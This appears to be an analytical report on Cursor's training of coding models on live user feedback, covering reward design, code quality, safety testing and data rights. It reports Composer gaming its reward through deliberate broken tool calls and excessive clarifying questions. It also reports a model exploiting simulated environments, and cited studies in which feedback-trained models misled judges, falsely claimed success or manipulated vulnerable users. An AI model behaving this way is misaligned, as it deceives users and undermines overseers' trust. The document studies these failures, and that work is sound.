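Cursor argues for real-time RL on the grounds that training conditions differ from real use, mainly because users are hard to simulate. Developers can train a model to play the user, but its errors then become part of the training, whereas training with real users avoids this source of error.

Cassano also describes a mismatch between simulated and real computers. Composer can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and it then tries tricks that earn reward there. Training on real sessions avoids this problem, though real sessions also have loopholes.

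This is a good argument that live sessions contain information that simulations lack, but it doesn't show how useful that information is. The direct test would be to use the same computing power for more simulated training and compare the results, and Cursor hasn't published such a comparison. Developers can also build some aspects of users' behaviour into constructed tasks. Cursor already has tests for ambiguous requests, mid-task interruptions, and questions that the agent should answer without editing code.

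Live training has a more basic limitation, which Cassano calls a paradox. People won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback to improve from. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation before putting the model in front of users. Failed experiments also do more harm with real people, because a strange answer may waste hours of a customer's time instead of just some computing time. Dzhulgakov calls real-time RL the "cherry on top", and Cassano hopes it will one day make a bigger contribution.

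Users also help to determine what Composer trains on, even when their reactions are never used as rewards. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Lee Robinson of Cursor, describes an outer and an inner loop. In the outer loop, Cursor collects ratings, comments and A/B results, classifies the weaknesses they reveal, and designs tests and harder training tasks to address them. In the inner loop, the model trains on those tasks.

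This indirect influence may well matter more than the direct updates, but Cursor hasn't compared the effect of either with that of the rest of its training. On the published evidence, most of Composer's ability to write code comes from Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining and simulated RL. Real-time RL has made a modest difference to how well the agent suits its users.

Cursor has since put even more effort into simulation. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and reported no new results for real-time RL when it announced the model. However, Jackson and colleagues plan to use live training to adapt Composer to particular organisations or types of work. One of these organisations could be an AI laboratory, and live feedback from its researchers would be much more relevant to AI research than feedback from the average customer.

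Cursor now belongs to a company that develops frontier models. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. In November the product took the name Grok Build but kept Cursor's agent harness, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

### Similar systems elsewhere

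Few other toolmakers are known to update an agent directly from users' live reactions. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, says developers currently use feedback in a mostly passive and offline way, extracting it from old logs for the next round of training. It identifies online learning as the next step.

GitHub uses live reactions mainly to decide which models to release. One summer, it tested nearly thirty candidates for its next-edit model, and none was good enough to replace the existing one. The version that succeeded, in November, showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. Those figures are close to Tab's 21% and 28%, even though GitHub's rewards came from a grader model. The two products had different starting points, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a company can achieve much of what Tab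 did without updating its model every two hours.

GitHub also checks whether users keep the completions they accept, much as Cursor does with its agent's edits. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model led users to accept and keep 20% more characters.

Cognition, which makes the Devin coding agent and the Windsurf editor, uses people's reactions to design the reward. With the training company Applied Compute, it built SWE-check, an agent that looks for bugs. Cognition copied Windsurf's tools into a simulated environment and studied how long people in internal trials waited before switching away from the agent. The developers used these times to set the reward's penalty for slowness. Applied Compute states that the training used code from public repositories and none from Windsurf's customers.

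Another Cognition model, SWE-1.6, shows why benchmarks aren't enough. An early version scored 11% higher than its predecessor on a difficult coding benchmark, but reinforcement learning had also made it overthink and check its own work too much, according to Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. To collect feedback on such behaviour, Cognition gave a small group of users early access. Its general approach is still close to Cursor's. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that both companies had trained their agents on very large numbers of simulated machines modelled on their own products.

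*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a completion model at Tencent Cloud on the code that its users eventually wrote. This code shows what the model should have suggested, whereas a rejection shows only that a suggestion was unwelcome. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor. Once the user has moved on, the system treats whatever is now between those two pieces of text as the right answer, and another language model trims it to a length that a user could check in seconds. The accept rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. However, the method imitates stored examples rather than using online reinforcement learning, and it treats the user's final code as correct even when it contains a bug.

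*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open research system that combines scores with corrections and updates the model while people use it. A judge model reads each of the agent's actions together with the user's next message or the output of a tool. It votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the user has written something like "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns this into a hint, which the system uses in much the same way as Composer 2.5's training does. A message such as "thanks, looks good" produces a reward but no hint.

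This partly addresses the credit assignment problem, because each action gets its own score and some get a specific correction. In the main experiments, the model adapted to a user's preferences within about ten sessions. But Wang and colleagues simulated those users, and Cursor considers users the hardest part to simulate.

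## What a user's reaction says about the quality of code

Cursor measures its progress by users' reactions. Tab's accept rate went up, and Composer's users complained less. These changes are evidence that the code also got better only to the extent that users notice what makes code good or bad and react to it.

### How much information a reaction carries

Information theory measures information in bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so unlikely outcomes carry more. If users accept 25% of suggestions, an acceptance carries log₂(4) = 2 bits and a rejection log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. The average is

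0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 ≈ 0.81 bits

At a 25% accept rate, a yes-or-no reaction carries at most 0.81 bits on average. It carries less about whether the code is correct, because users reject some correct code and accept some faulty code. If 40% of suggestions are correct, and users accept 55% of the correct ones and 5% of the others, the overall accept rate is still 25%. In that case, a reaction carries an average of 0.24 bits about correctness. The other 0.57 bits are what Cursor would still learn from the reaction if it already knew whether the code was correct.

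A user's reaction to a suggestion also depends a good deal on what the user is doing at the time. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing when Copilot made each suggestion. A model predicted 61.9% of the programmers' reactions correctly without these labels and 83.6% with them.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,329 developer reactions to code suggestions at a large technology company. Its model predicted 92.2% of reactions correctly on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, which leaves at most 0.4 bits of uncertainty per reaction. The model relied on features that don't describe the suggested code, such as the developer's past acceptance rate and the editor version, although the editor version partly reflects which language model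 produced the code. The code mattered more in the Copilot data, where predictions got much worse when Mozannar and colleagues withheld the suggestion from their model.

A test suite can carry far more information than a user's reaction. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with an average of 67 functional tests per task, so the results could in principle carry up to 67 bits. In practice they carry less, because tests tend to fail together and training often reduces the results to a single pass or fail, which is at most one bit. But that bit depends only on the code, and developers can run the same task as often as they like.

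Written corrections can also carry more information than a click. A typical CursorBench solution changes 181 lines, so a user who points out which line is wrong supplies up to log₂(181) ≈ 7.5 bits. Saying what the line should be can add more.

Each reaction provides little information, but Cursor makes up for this by collecting an enormous number of them. This averages out only random errors. If users consistently accept a certain kind of faulty code, more data will train the model to produce it more reliably.

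### Accepted, kept, correct, maintainable and secure code

Consider a feature that lets a company's customers download their invoices. An AI-written version can meet one standard and fail the next:

| Code that is... | ...but isn't | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Kept | The programmer accepts the code because it is close to what they want, then rewrites most of it. |
| Kept | Correct | The code stays for months, but it gets the total wrong on the rare invoices that include a refund. |
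| Correct | Maintainable | Every total is right, but the tax rules appear in six places, and the next person to change them will probably miss one. |
| Maintainable | Secure | The code is short and clear, but any customer can read another's invoice by changing the number in the web address. |

Cursor tracks whether Composer's edits persist in the codebase. This is better than counting acceptances because it reflects users who change their minds after accepting an edit. But code also survives or disappears for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines that humans and coding agents had added to 215 open-source projects. A file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether someone would later modify an agent's code than the code itself was. Only 36% of the changes to agents' code were bug fixes. Rewarding persistence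 would therefore penalise some good code in files that change often and reward some bad code in files that rarely change.

It also takes a long time to find out whether code lasts. Among lines that someone modified, the median line lasted about 40 days before the change, whereas Composer's training cycle takes five hours. A reward used in such a short cycle can only detect code that users undo almost immediately.

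Even with months of data, whether developers seem to modify AI code sooner than human code depends on how researchers count. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab ran 88 analyses of the same projects. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers modified code from Devin sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project often changing together, only 3 of the 22 did. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long a Composer edit had to survive or how they counted, so it's hard to know what the reported rise in persistence means.

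Whether code is correct is easier to test, but tests miss problems that people catch. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, because of poor style, damage to other code, or a failure to solve the actual problem. That estimate adjusts for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had merged. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments. Still, careful human review clearly adds something to tests, though a user who glances at a change and moves on adds much less.

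Maintainability usually shows up later, when someone has to build on the code. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program and then extend it several times as the requirements grew. They calculated each function's complexity from its length and the number of paths through it, and measured the share of a program's complexity that was in functions with more than ten paths. That share rose in 77% of runs. Composer 2 met the new requirements in 16.3% of the stages, compared with 9.7% for Kimi K2.5, the model it was built on. But its code was no better organised, because 72% of the complexity was in functions with more than ten paths for both models.

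*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high and slowed later work. These projects adopted Cursor by March 2025, before it trained Tab or Composer on live reactions, so that training can't have caused these problems. But the delay is a problem for any such training, because users enjoy the speed long before the complexity slows them down.

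Users' reactions reveal least about security. Zhao and colleagues collected features that human programmers had once implemented with a vulnerability and later fixed. They had agents implement these features again, then ran functional and security tests on the code. In their experiments, the best agent produced working code for 57% of the features, but only about a fifth of those solutions were secure.

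Newer models do better but still fail often. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports results on this benchmark from Endor Labs, a security company. Claude Fable 5.1 passed the functional tests on 87.2% of tasks, but 57% of those 156 working patches still contained the vulnerability. In one task, from the compiler for the Vyper programming language, the secure version copies an array's data before recording its length. If the two lines are swapped, all the functional tests still pass and a user who tried the program would notice nothing wrong, but an attacker may be able to write outside the array.

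Users may prefer insecure code if it matches the rest of their project. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. Agents asked to review their own vulnerable code identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. This suggests that the assistant's developer could partly remedy the problem by having a model review each session's code for vulnerabilities and lowering the reward when it finds any, instead of waiting for users to object. Few users would object, since *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites earlier research in which programmers skipped critical review of AI-written code and rated it as more secure than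 human code.

### Acceptance as a reward can favour short suggestions

Mozannar and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether acceptance measures quality, using the Copilot data behind their filter. Programmers had accepted 33,523 of the 168,807 suggestions in that data. The researchers suspected that a system choosing suggestions by their chance of acceptance would choose very short ones. The first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution, so programmers are more likely to accept it.

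To test this, they trained a model to predict acceptance from the code and the suggestion. They then took 164 Python problems with known solutions from the HumanEval benchmark. For each problem, the candidate suggestions were the first word or symbol of the correct solution, the first two, and so on up to the complete solution. Every candidate was correct up to the point where it stopped, so the ideal choice was always the complete solution.

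When the model was given only the problem description, the suggestion it rated highest could be any length. When it was also given the first one to three lines of the solution, its top-rated suggestion was in the shortest fifth of possible lengths for more than 60 of the 164 problems, and was just the first word or symbol for at least 40. A programmer who received such suggestions would accept a large share of them but get very little help.

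Mozannar and colleagues note that Copilot may itself have shown mostly short suggestions, which would bias the model that learned from them. They also didn't train a language model on this reward or show the chosen suggestions to anyone. The experiment therefore shows a flaw in the reward, but not how badly a trained model would exploit it.

The reward can depend on the size of a suggestion, as it does for Tab. Suppose that each line of a seven-line solution has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, and that users accept only code that is entirely right. They would accept the first line 90% of the time and the whole solution 48% of the time. With a threshold of 25%, the average reward is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 for the first line and only 0.23 for the whole solution. If Cursor multiplied the reward by the number of lines, the average for the whole solution would rise to 1.6,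 while the first line's would stay at 0.65.

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest accept rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it started counting the characters that users keep. During reinforcement learning for a new Copilot model, an early version instead padded its code with comments, so the developers added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

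### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer raised its reward without doing better work. In the first, Cursor originally excluded sessions with invalid tool calls from training, and Composer began to make such calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Discarding a session has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. Cursor hasn't published its real rewards, but suppose that success earns +1 and failure −1:

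| Task | Genuine attempt | Broken call, session discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90% chance of success) | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Hard (20% chance of success) | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

On the hard task, the model was better off making a broken call than a genuine attempt. Training never rewarded broken calls directly, since those sessions weren't in the data. But every failed attempt made the ordinary actions less likely, and because probabilities add up to 1, broken calls became more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping those sessions in the data and treating broken calls as negative examples. With this change, a genuine attempt has the higher reward in the table, even on the hard task.

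In the other case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depends on the edits it makes and it can't be penalised for code it doesn't write. Some of this was welcome, since an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But at some point another question hinders the user more than it helps, and the reward should then favour making the edit. Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in the reward kept this from ever happening. Composer's rate of editing fell sharply and would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but hasn't published the new formula.

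Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which works well because someone who is typing loses little when Tab makes no suggestion. But a user who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it fixed, so the agent's reward should penalize inaction.

### Failures that users don't report

Cursor responds to concerns about reward hacking by arguing that live users make it harder to get away with. In simulated RL, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and won't tolerate cheating, so Jackson and colleagues treat each attempted hack as a bug report that helps them improve the training system.

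This is partly right. Both of Composer's tricks made it less useful in ways that users could notice, and Cursor fixed both. But users' reactions alone didn't correct the behaviour. The faulty rewards kept reinforcing it until Cursor's staff stepped in, and in the case of the questions, a chart of editing rates alerted them. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But even users who want secure code can't react to a vulnerability they haven't seen.

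Training on people's approval can even make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a standard method of reinforcement learning from human preferences, then asked people to judge its programs within a few minutes. The training made the programs more convincing but not more correct, and the rate at which people approved wrong programs rose by 18.3%. A user who quickly checks an agent's edit judges code under similar conditions.

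Evidence from outside coding suggests that this kind of training can produce deception. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

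In another scenario, the model played a therapist, and only 2% of the users were easily influenced. The model learned to recognise them from what they had written, encouraged their harmful habits, and treated everyone else normally. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed nothing unusual. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings but made things worse in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

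The users were simulated, and the researchers chose scenarios in which they expected trouble, so the results show what can happen but not how often. The booking scenario is the closest to coding, because a coding agent also does most of its work where the user can't see it. An agent that falsely reports passing tests might please its user for days. However, neither of the hacks that Cursor has published involved lying or flattery. Code also offers some protection that conversation doesn't, because a crash will annoy even a user whom the agent has flattered.

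In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The model did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

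Cursor's A/B test had a weakness because it used the same kind of evidence as the training. If users like being flattered, flattery raises both the reward and the test result. Composer 1.5's A/B test had the same weakness.

### Safety testing when the model changes several times a day

Developers usually test a model for safety before each release. OpenAI describes automatic evaluations, extended hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, it concluded that no launch is "small" and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, even when the numbers look good.

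Cursor can't repeat such a process every five hours. Jackson and colleagues name only one of the automatic checks it runs before each release, CursorBench, which measures coding. OpenAI finished rolling out its update on a Friday, was sure of the problem by Sunday, and took about 24 hours from Monday to restore the old version. A company on Cursor's schedule would have released eight to ten more checkpoints between that Friday and Sunday.

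Frequent releases do have advantages. Each update is small, the previous version is only hours old, and a developer that finds a problem can change the reward and release an updated model the same day.

But small changes add up. Suppose a developer runs a security test with 186 tasks on every checkpoint, and the model passes 40% of them. The difference between two checkpoints' scores then has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If each update lowered the true pass rate by 0.2 points, comparing neighbouring checkpoints would not reveal it. After ten days and 48 checkpoints, the pass rate would have fallen by almost 10 points. The developer would have a fair chance of detecting this if they also compared each checkpoint with a fixed older version.

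Testing this often also produces false alarms. With 20 separate tests, each wrongly signalling a problem 5% of the time, a developer would get an average of one false alarm per checkpoint, or almost five a day. Staff could rerun the failed tests, which takes time out of a five-hour cycle, or they could tolerate larger drops and miss more real problems. Changing the threshold would not catch behaviour that the tests don't cover, such as the selective manipulation of 2% of users.

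A developer could run the automatic tests on every checkpoint and have experts examine one checkpoint a week. By the time the experts finished, however, the developer would have deployed about thirty newer checkpoints. The experts' approval would apply to the current model only if the automatic tests could rule out any important change since the checkpoint they examined.

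## Stored coding sessions as training data, and who may use them

A developer that doesn't want to release a new model every few hours can store its users' sessions and train on them later. Experts then have a fixed model to examine before release. The drawbacks of waiting depend on how the developer uses the sessions.

### Three ways to train on a stored session

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to speed up a search page. The agent reads some files and makes the page reuse recent search results. The programmer replies, "now it shows the old price after I change a product". The agent fixes this, and the programmer keeps the code.

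The simplest way to use this record is to train a new model to predict each token of it, as in pretraining, including the programmer's complaint and the output of the tools. The model learns what people ask for, what tends to go wrong and how users describe those problems. But this training has no reward, so the model learns to predict the agent's mistake as well as the correction, unless the developer cuts the mistake out.

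Users write very little of the text in a coding session. A typical CursorBench request is about 100 tokens long, which is 0.1% of a session of 100,000 tokens. Nearly everything else is code, tool output and the agent's writing.

A developer can also train a new model to reproduce the agent's actions in sessions that ended well. In policy-gradient notation, this sets Ψ to 1 for the chosen sessions and 0 for all others, and takes both the situations and the actions from an older model. The new model learns nothing from the failed sessions, whereas Tab learns when not to make a suggestion mostly from suggestions that users rejected.

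The examples also cover only the situations the older model got into. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that this model takes about 110 steps per task on the latest CursorBench. If a model trained on examples has a 1% chance at each step of doing something the examples don't cover, it has only a 33% chance of completing 110 steps without doing so. Otherwise, it has to recover from a situation it never met in training. On-policy learning avoids this problem because the model practises in the situations its own actions lead to.

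Reweighting the old data can't close this gap. If the new model gives each of the 110 recorded actions a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the whole session gets a weight of 1.05¹¹⁰, or about 214. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 1/280. A handful of sessions would dominate the update. The developer would also need the old model's probabilities, which it may not have if another company's model produced the sessions.

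Having a newer model redo the examples is a partial remedy. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* says the company had Grok 4.5 regenerate the worked examples for fine-tuning its successor, then removed bad ones with model-based checks. Cursor hasn't said how many of these examples began as customers' sessions. If the shop's session were among them, the programmer's complaint might no longer apply, because the new agent might not make the same mistake.

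The third option is to turn the session into a task. The developer restores the shop's code to its original state, gives the new model the same request, and scores the result with automatic tests. The model takes its own actions, so the data is on-policy, and it can make as many attempts as the developer likes. The programmer is no longer there to react, but the developer can write the complaint as a test that changes a product's price and then runs a search. This probably preserves more of what the programmer knew than the other two methods. It only works when the developer has the code, can run it and can express the complaint as a test, which is hard for a complaint like "this is too complicated".

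### Grok 4.5 and the contribution of user data

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes the model as learning about existing software and how developers and agents work together from trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Cursor hasn't published how much of that data is simply code. Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as writing that the Cursor data was added during "supplemental training" of a base model called V9. That sounds like the first method, text prediction, much like the continued pretraining of Composer 2.

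According to SpaceXAI's own figures, which Axios reported at the launch, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks but did not beat the largest and newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8.

How much of this came from users? The natural comparison is with Composer 2.5, Cursor's previous model, but almost everything changed between the two:

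| | Composer 2.5 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Kimi K2.5, with 1.04 trillion parameters | V9, with 1.5 trillion parameters |
| Focus of the training data | Code | Code, science, research papers and other knowledge work |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | Software engineering | Software engineering and broader knowledge work |

SpaceXAI also had far more computing power than Cursor could have afforded alone. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, SpaceXAI used tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. For the reinforcement learning, Cursor looked for problems that the best existing models failed at, and had groups of agents build many of the environments. Any of these changes could account for a large improvement.

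Cursor may have trained Composer 2.5 on user data. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data for the model's extra pretraining and fine-tuning as undisclosed.

A proper test would train one copy of V9 on the Cursor data and another on the same number of tokens of public code, then put both through identical reinforcement learning. A second comparison could keep the customers' code but remove the conversations, to find out whether the conversations add anything beyond the code. Cursor ran a similar experiment on a smaller model when it varied the amount of code training for Composer 2, but it has published no such result for user data.

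### Cursor's own code in the training data

CursorBench consists of tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers and should have been the best test of Grok 4.5 for Cursor's purposes, but the model's training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. Cursor disclosed that this gave the model an advantage of unclear size, left CursorBench out of the published results, and removed the data for future models.

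Even a small overlap can matter. If a model can solve half of the tasks without leaked answers, and the leaked code contains the answers to a tenth of all the tasks, its score rises by 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points. The model may also score higher without seeing any answers, because it has learned the codebase's layout and how Cursor's engineers prefer to write code.

That second kind of knowledge is useful to Cursor's engineers, because an assistant that has studied a company's code should be better at working on it. But this improvement doesn't show that the model became a better programmer in general. The same problem affects any benchmark that a company builds from its users' sessions while training on those users' data, unless the company carefully separates the benchmark from the training data.

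### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026. According to 9to5Mac, it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. That matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and was one point behind Anthropic's Fable 5. Cursor credits a longer supplemental training run, model-generated data on reasoning and technical concepts, "high-quality engineering data" and a better training recipe. Some of the engineering data may come from users, but the only new source Cursor clearly identifies is text written by other models.

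For Grok 4.7, Cursor credits a new, larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. It doesn't mention user data at all. It published these scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (software) | 46.3 | 40.4 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE (software) | 71.0 | 65.2 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
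| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line tasks) | 37.6 | 20.3 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0 | 53.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
| Harvey (legal work) | 19.6 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 56.7 | 48.5 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Grok 4.7's scores show no sign that trillions of tokens from a code editor gave it a special advantage. Such an advantage should be clearest in coding, but Grok's biggest leads over both rivals are in electrical engineering and law. It is 20 points behind Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench and also trails on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark. These results aren't strong evidence against the value of user data, because Anthropic and OpenAI have their own coding agents and may have similar data, and Grok might have done worse without Cursor's.

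The next models will be no easier to interpret, because the size of the model is changing again. 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Musk's remarks from September that Grok 4.7 was roughly equal to Claude Opus 5.0 and that Grok 4.8 would have 2.5 trillion parameters.

### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

The sale of Cursor may give some indication of the data's value, even if the training results can't. SpaceX secured the right to buy Cursor in April 2026, agreed to the purchase in June and completed it on 14 August, paying $60 billion in its own shares. Sacra's investment analysis *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* lists the record of developers' edits and completions as one motive, because SpaceXAI needed it to build a competitive coding model.

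But SpaceX got much more than data. Fortune (2026) describes the aim as acquiring a strong coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Cursor also brought in $608 million between the completion of the purchase and the end of September, according to SpaceX's financial filing, as reported in 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). That is an annual rate of more than $4.5 billion, so SpaceX paid roughly 13 times revenue for a fast-growing company. The data may have been valuable, but the price isn't evidence of that, because the rest of the business could explain it.

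Cursor itself gave computing power as the reason for the sale. On the day the sale closed, Cursor (2026) wrote that it would gain access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs and could offer better models at lower cost. It needed to cut costs. Sacra estimates that Cursor spent about $1.20 on serving customers for every dollar they paid, a gross margin of about −20%.

Grok 4.5 came out in July, before the purchase was complete, so SpaceXAI had already trained on Cursor's data as a partner and didn't need to own the company to get access. Ownership lets SpaceX keep the data from competitors and secure a supply of new sessions, and part of the price may have been for that.

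### OpenAI's withdrawal and its reversal

On 28 August, two weeks after the sale, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also withheld Astra, its next model, for which it felt a greater responsibility to prevent misuse.

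The violation Musk admitted was distillation, training one model on another's outputs. A coding tool is a very good place to collect such outputs. IDC, a market research firm, points out in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that Cursor could supply a concentrated stream of OpenAI model outputs on debugging, code review and other complex tasks, which would be useful for training Grok. IDC adds that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing the models.

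Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that talks with OpenAI were under way and that Cursor had long relied on OpenAI as a neutral supplier, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*. Cursor also said that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its user traffic.

The cut-off never happened. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the deadline when 12 November came. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models, now including Astra, in the product, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

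OpenAI was concerned about its own models' outputs, so it evidently considers the outputs of a strong coding agent valuable to a competitor. It didn't mention users' reactions, so its concern is little evidence of their value. Even the evidence about outputs is weakened by OpenAI's other reasons to act. Its contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, so it had to decide quickly, and it had just spent a year in court with Musk. IDC notes that Anthropic, which had an equally good reason to worry about distillation, kept supplying Cursor, perhaps because it wanted access to SpaceX's computing power.

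The dispute raises the awkward question of how much Grok 4.5 learned from Cursor's users and how much from other companies' models. In many of Cursor's stored sessions, another company's model wrote the code, so a new model trained on them may learn from that model and hardly at all from the user. Cursor hasn't explained whether it removed those sessions, removed only the agent's side of them, or had few of them to begin with. Any measured benefit from "user data" would need to be separated from the effect of distillation before it counted as evidence that users had taught the model something.

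### Whose sessions a company may train on

When a setting called Privacy Mode is off, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to store the user's codebase data, prompts, editor actions and code snippets, and to train its models on them. When it is on, neither Cursor nor its outside model suppliers may train on the user's code.

When individuals create an account, they choose whether to allow training on their sessions, and mistakes are easy to make. DeleteMe, a privacy company, published a guide whose writer had allowed training by accident. For teams, Privacy Mode is on by default, so a business's sessions enter the training data only if somebody changes the setting. Cursor also lets administrators enforce Privacy Mode, so individual programmers often can't turn it off.

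Other suppliers had made a similar distinction between individuals and businesses by early 2026. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in autumn 2025 to let it train on the Claude Code sessions of individual subscribers who allow it. OpenAI trained on individuals' conversations unless they opted out. GitHub announced in March 2026 that it would do the same with the sessions of individual Copilot users from late April. All three excluded business customers by default.

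The user's permission isn't always enough to train on a coding session. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and OpenAI describes xAI's terms as similar. A customer who turns Privacy Mode off can let Cursor train on their prompts and code, but can't waive OpenAI's restrictions on what an OpenAI model wrote. Cursor could keep the customer's request and discard the agent's replies, but if the customer accepted those replies, their codebase contains the restricted output too.

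### How the exclusions skew the data

Suppose that 60 of every 100 sessions come from businesses and 40 from individuals. If 5% of the business sessions and half of the individual ones are open to training, the company can use 3 business sessions and 20 individual ones. Businesses do 60% of the work but supply only 13% of the data. (These shares are made up, since Cursor doesn't publish the real ones.)

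This matters because the two groups probably want different things. Someone building the first version of an app alone may be happy with code that works today. A bank's programmer may reject the same code because it ignores the bank's conventions or six other systems depend on the file it changes. A model that learns mostly from the first kind of user will tend to favour speed over caution, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

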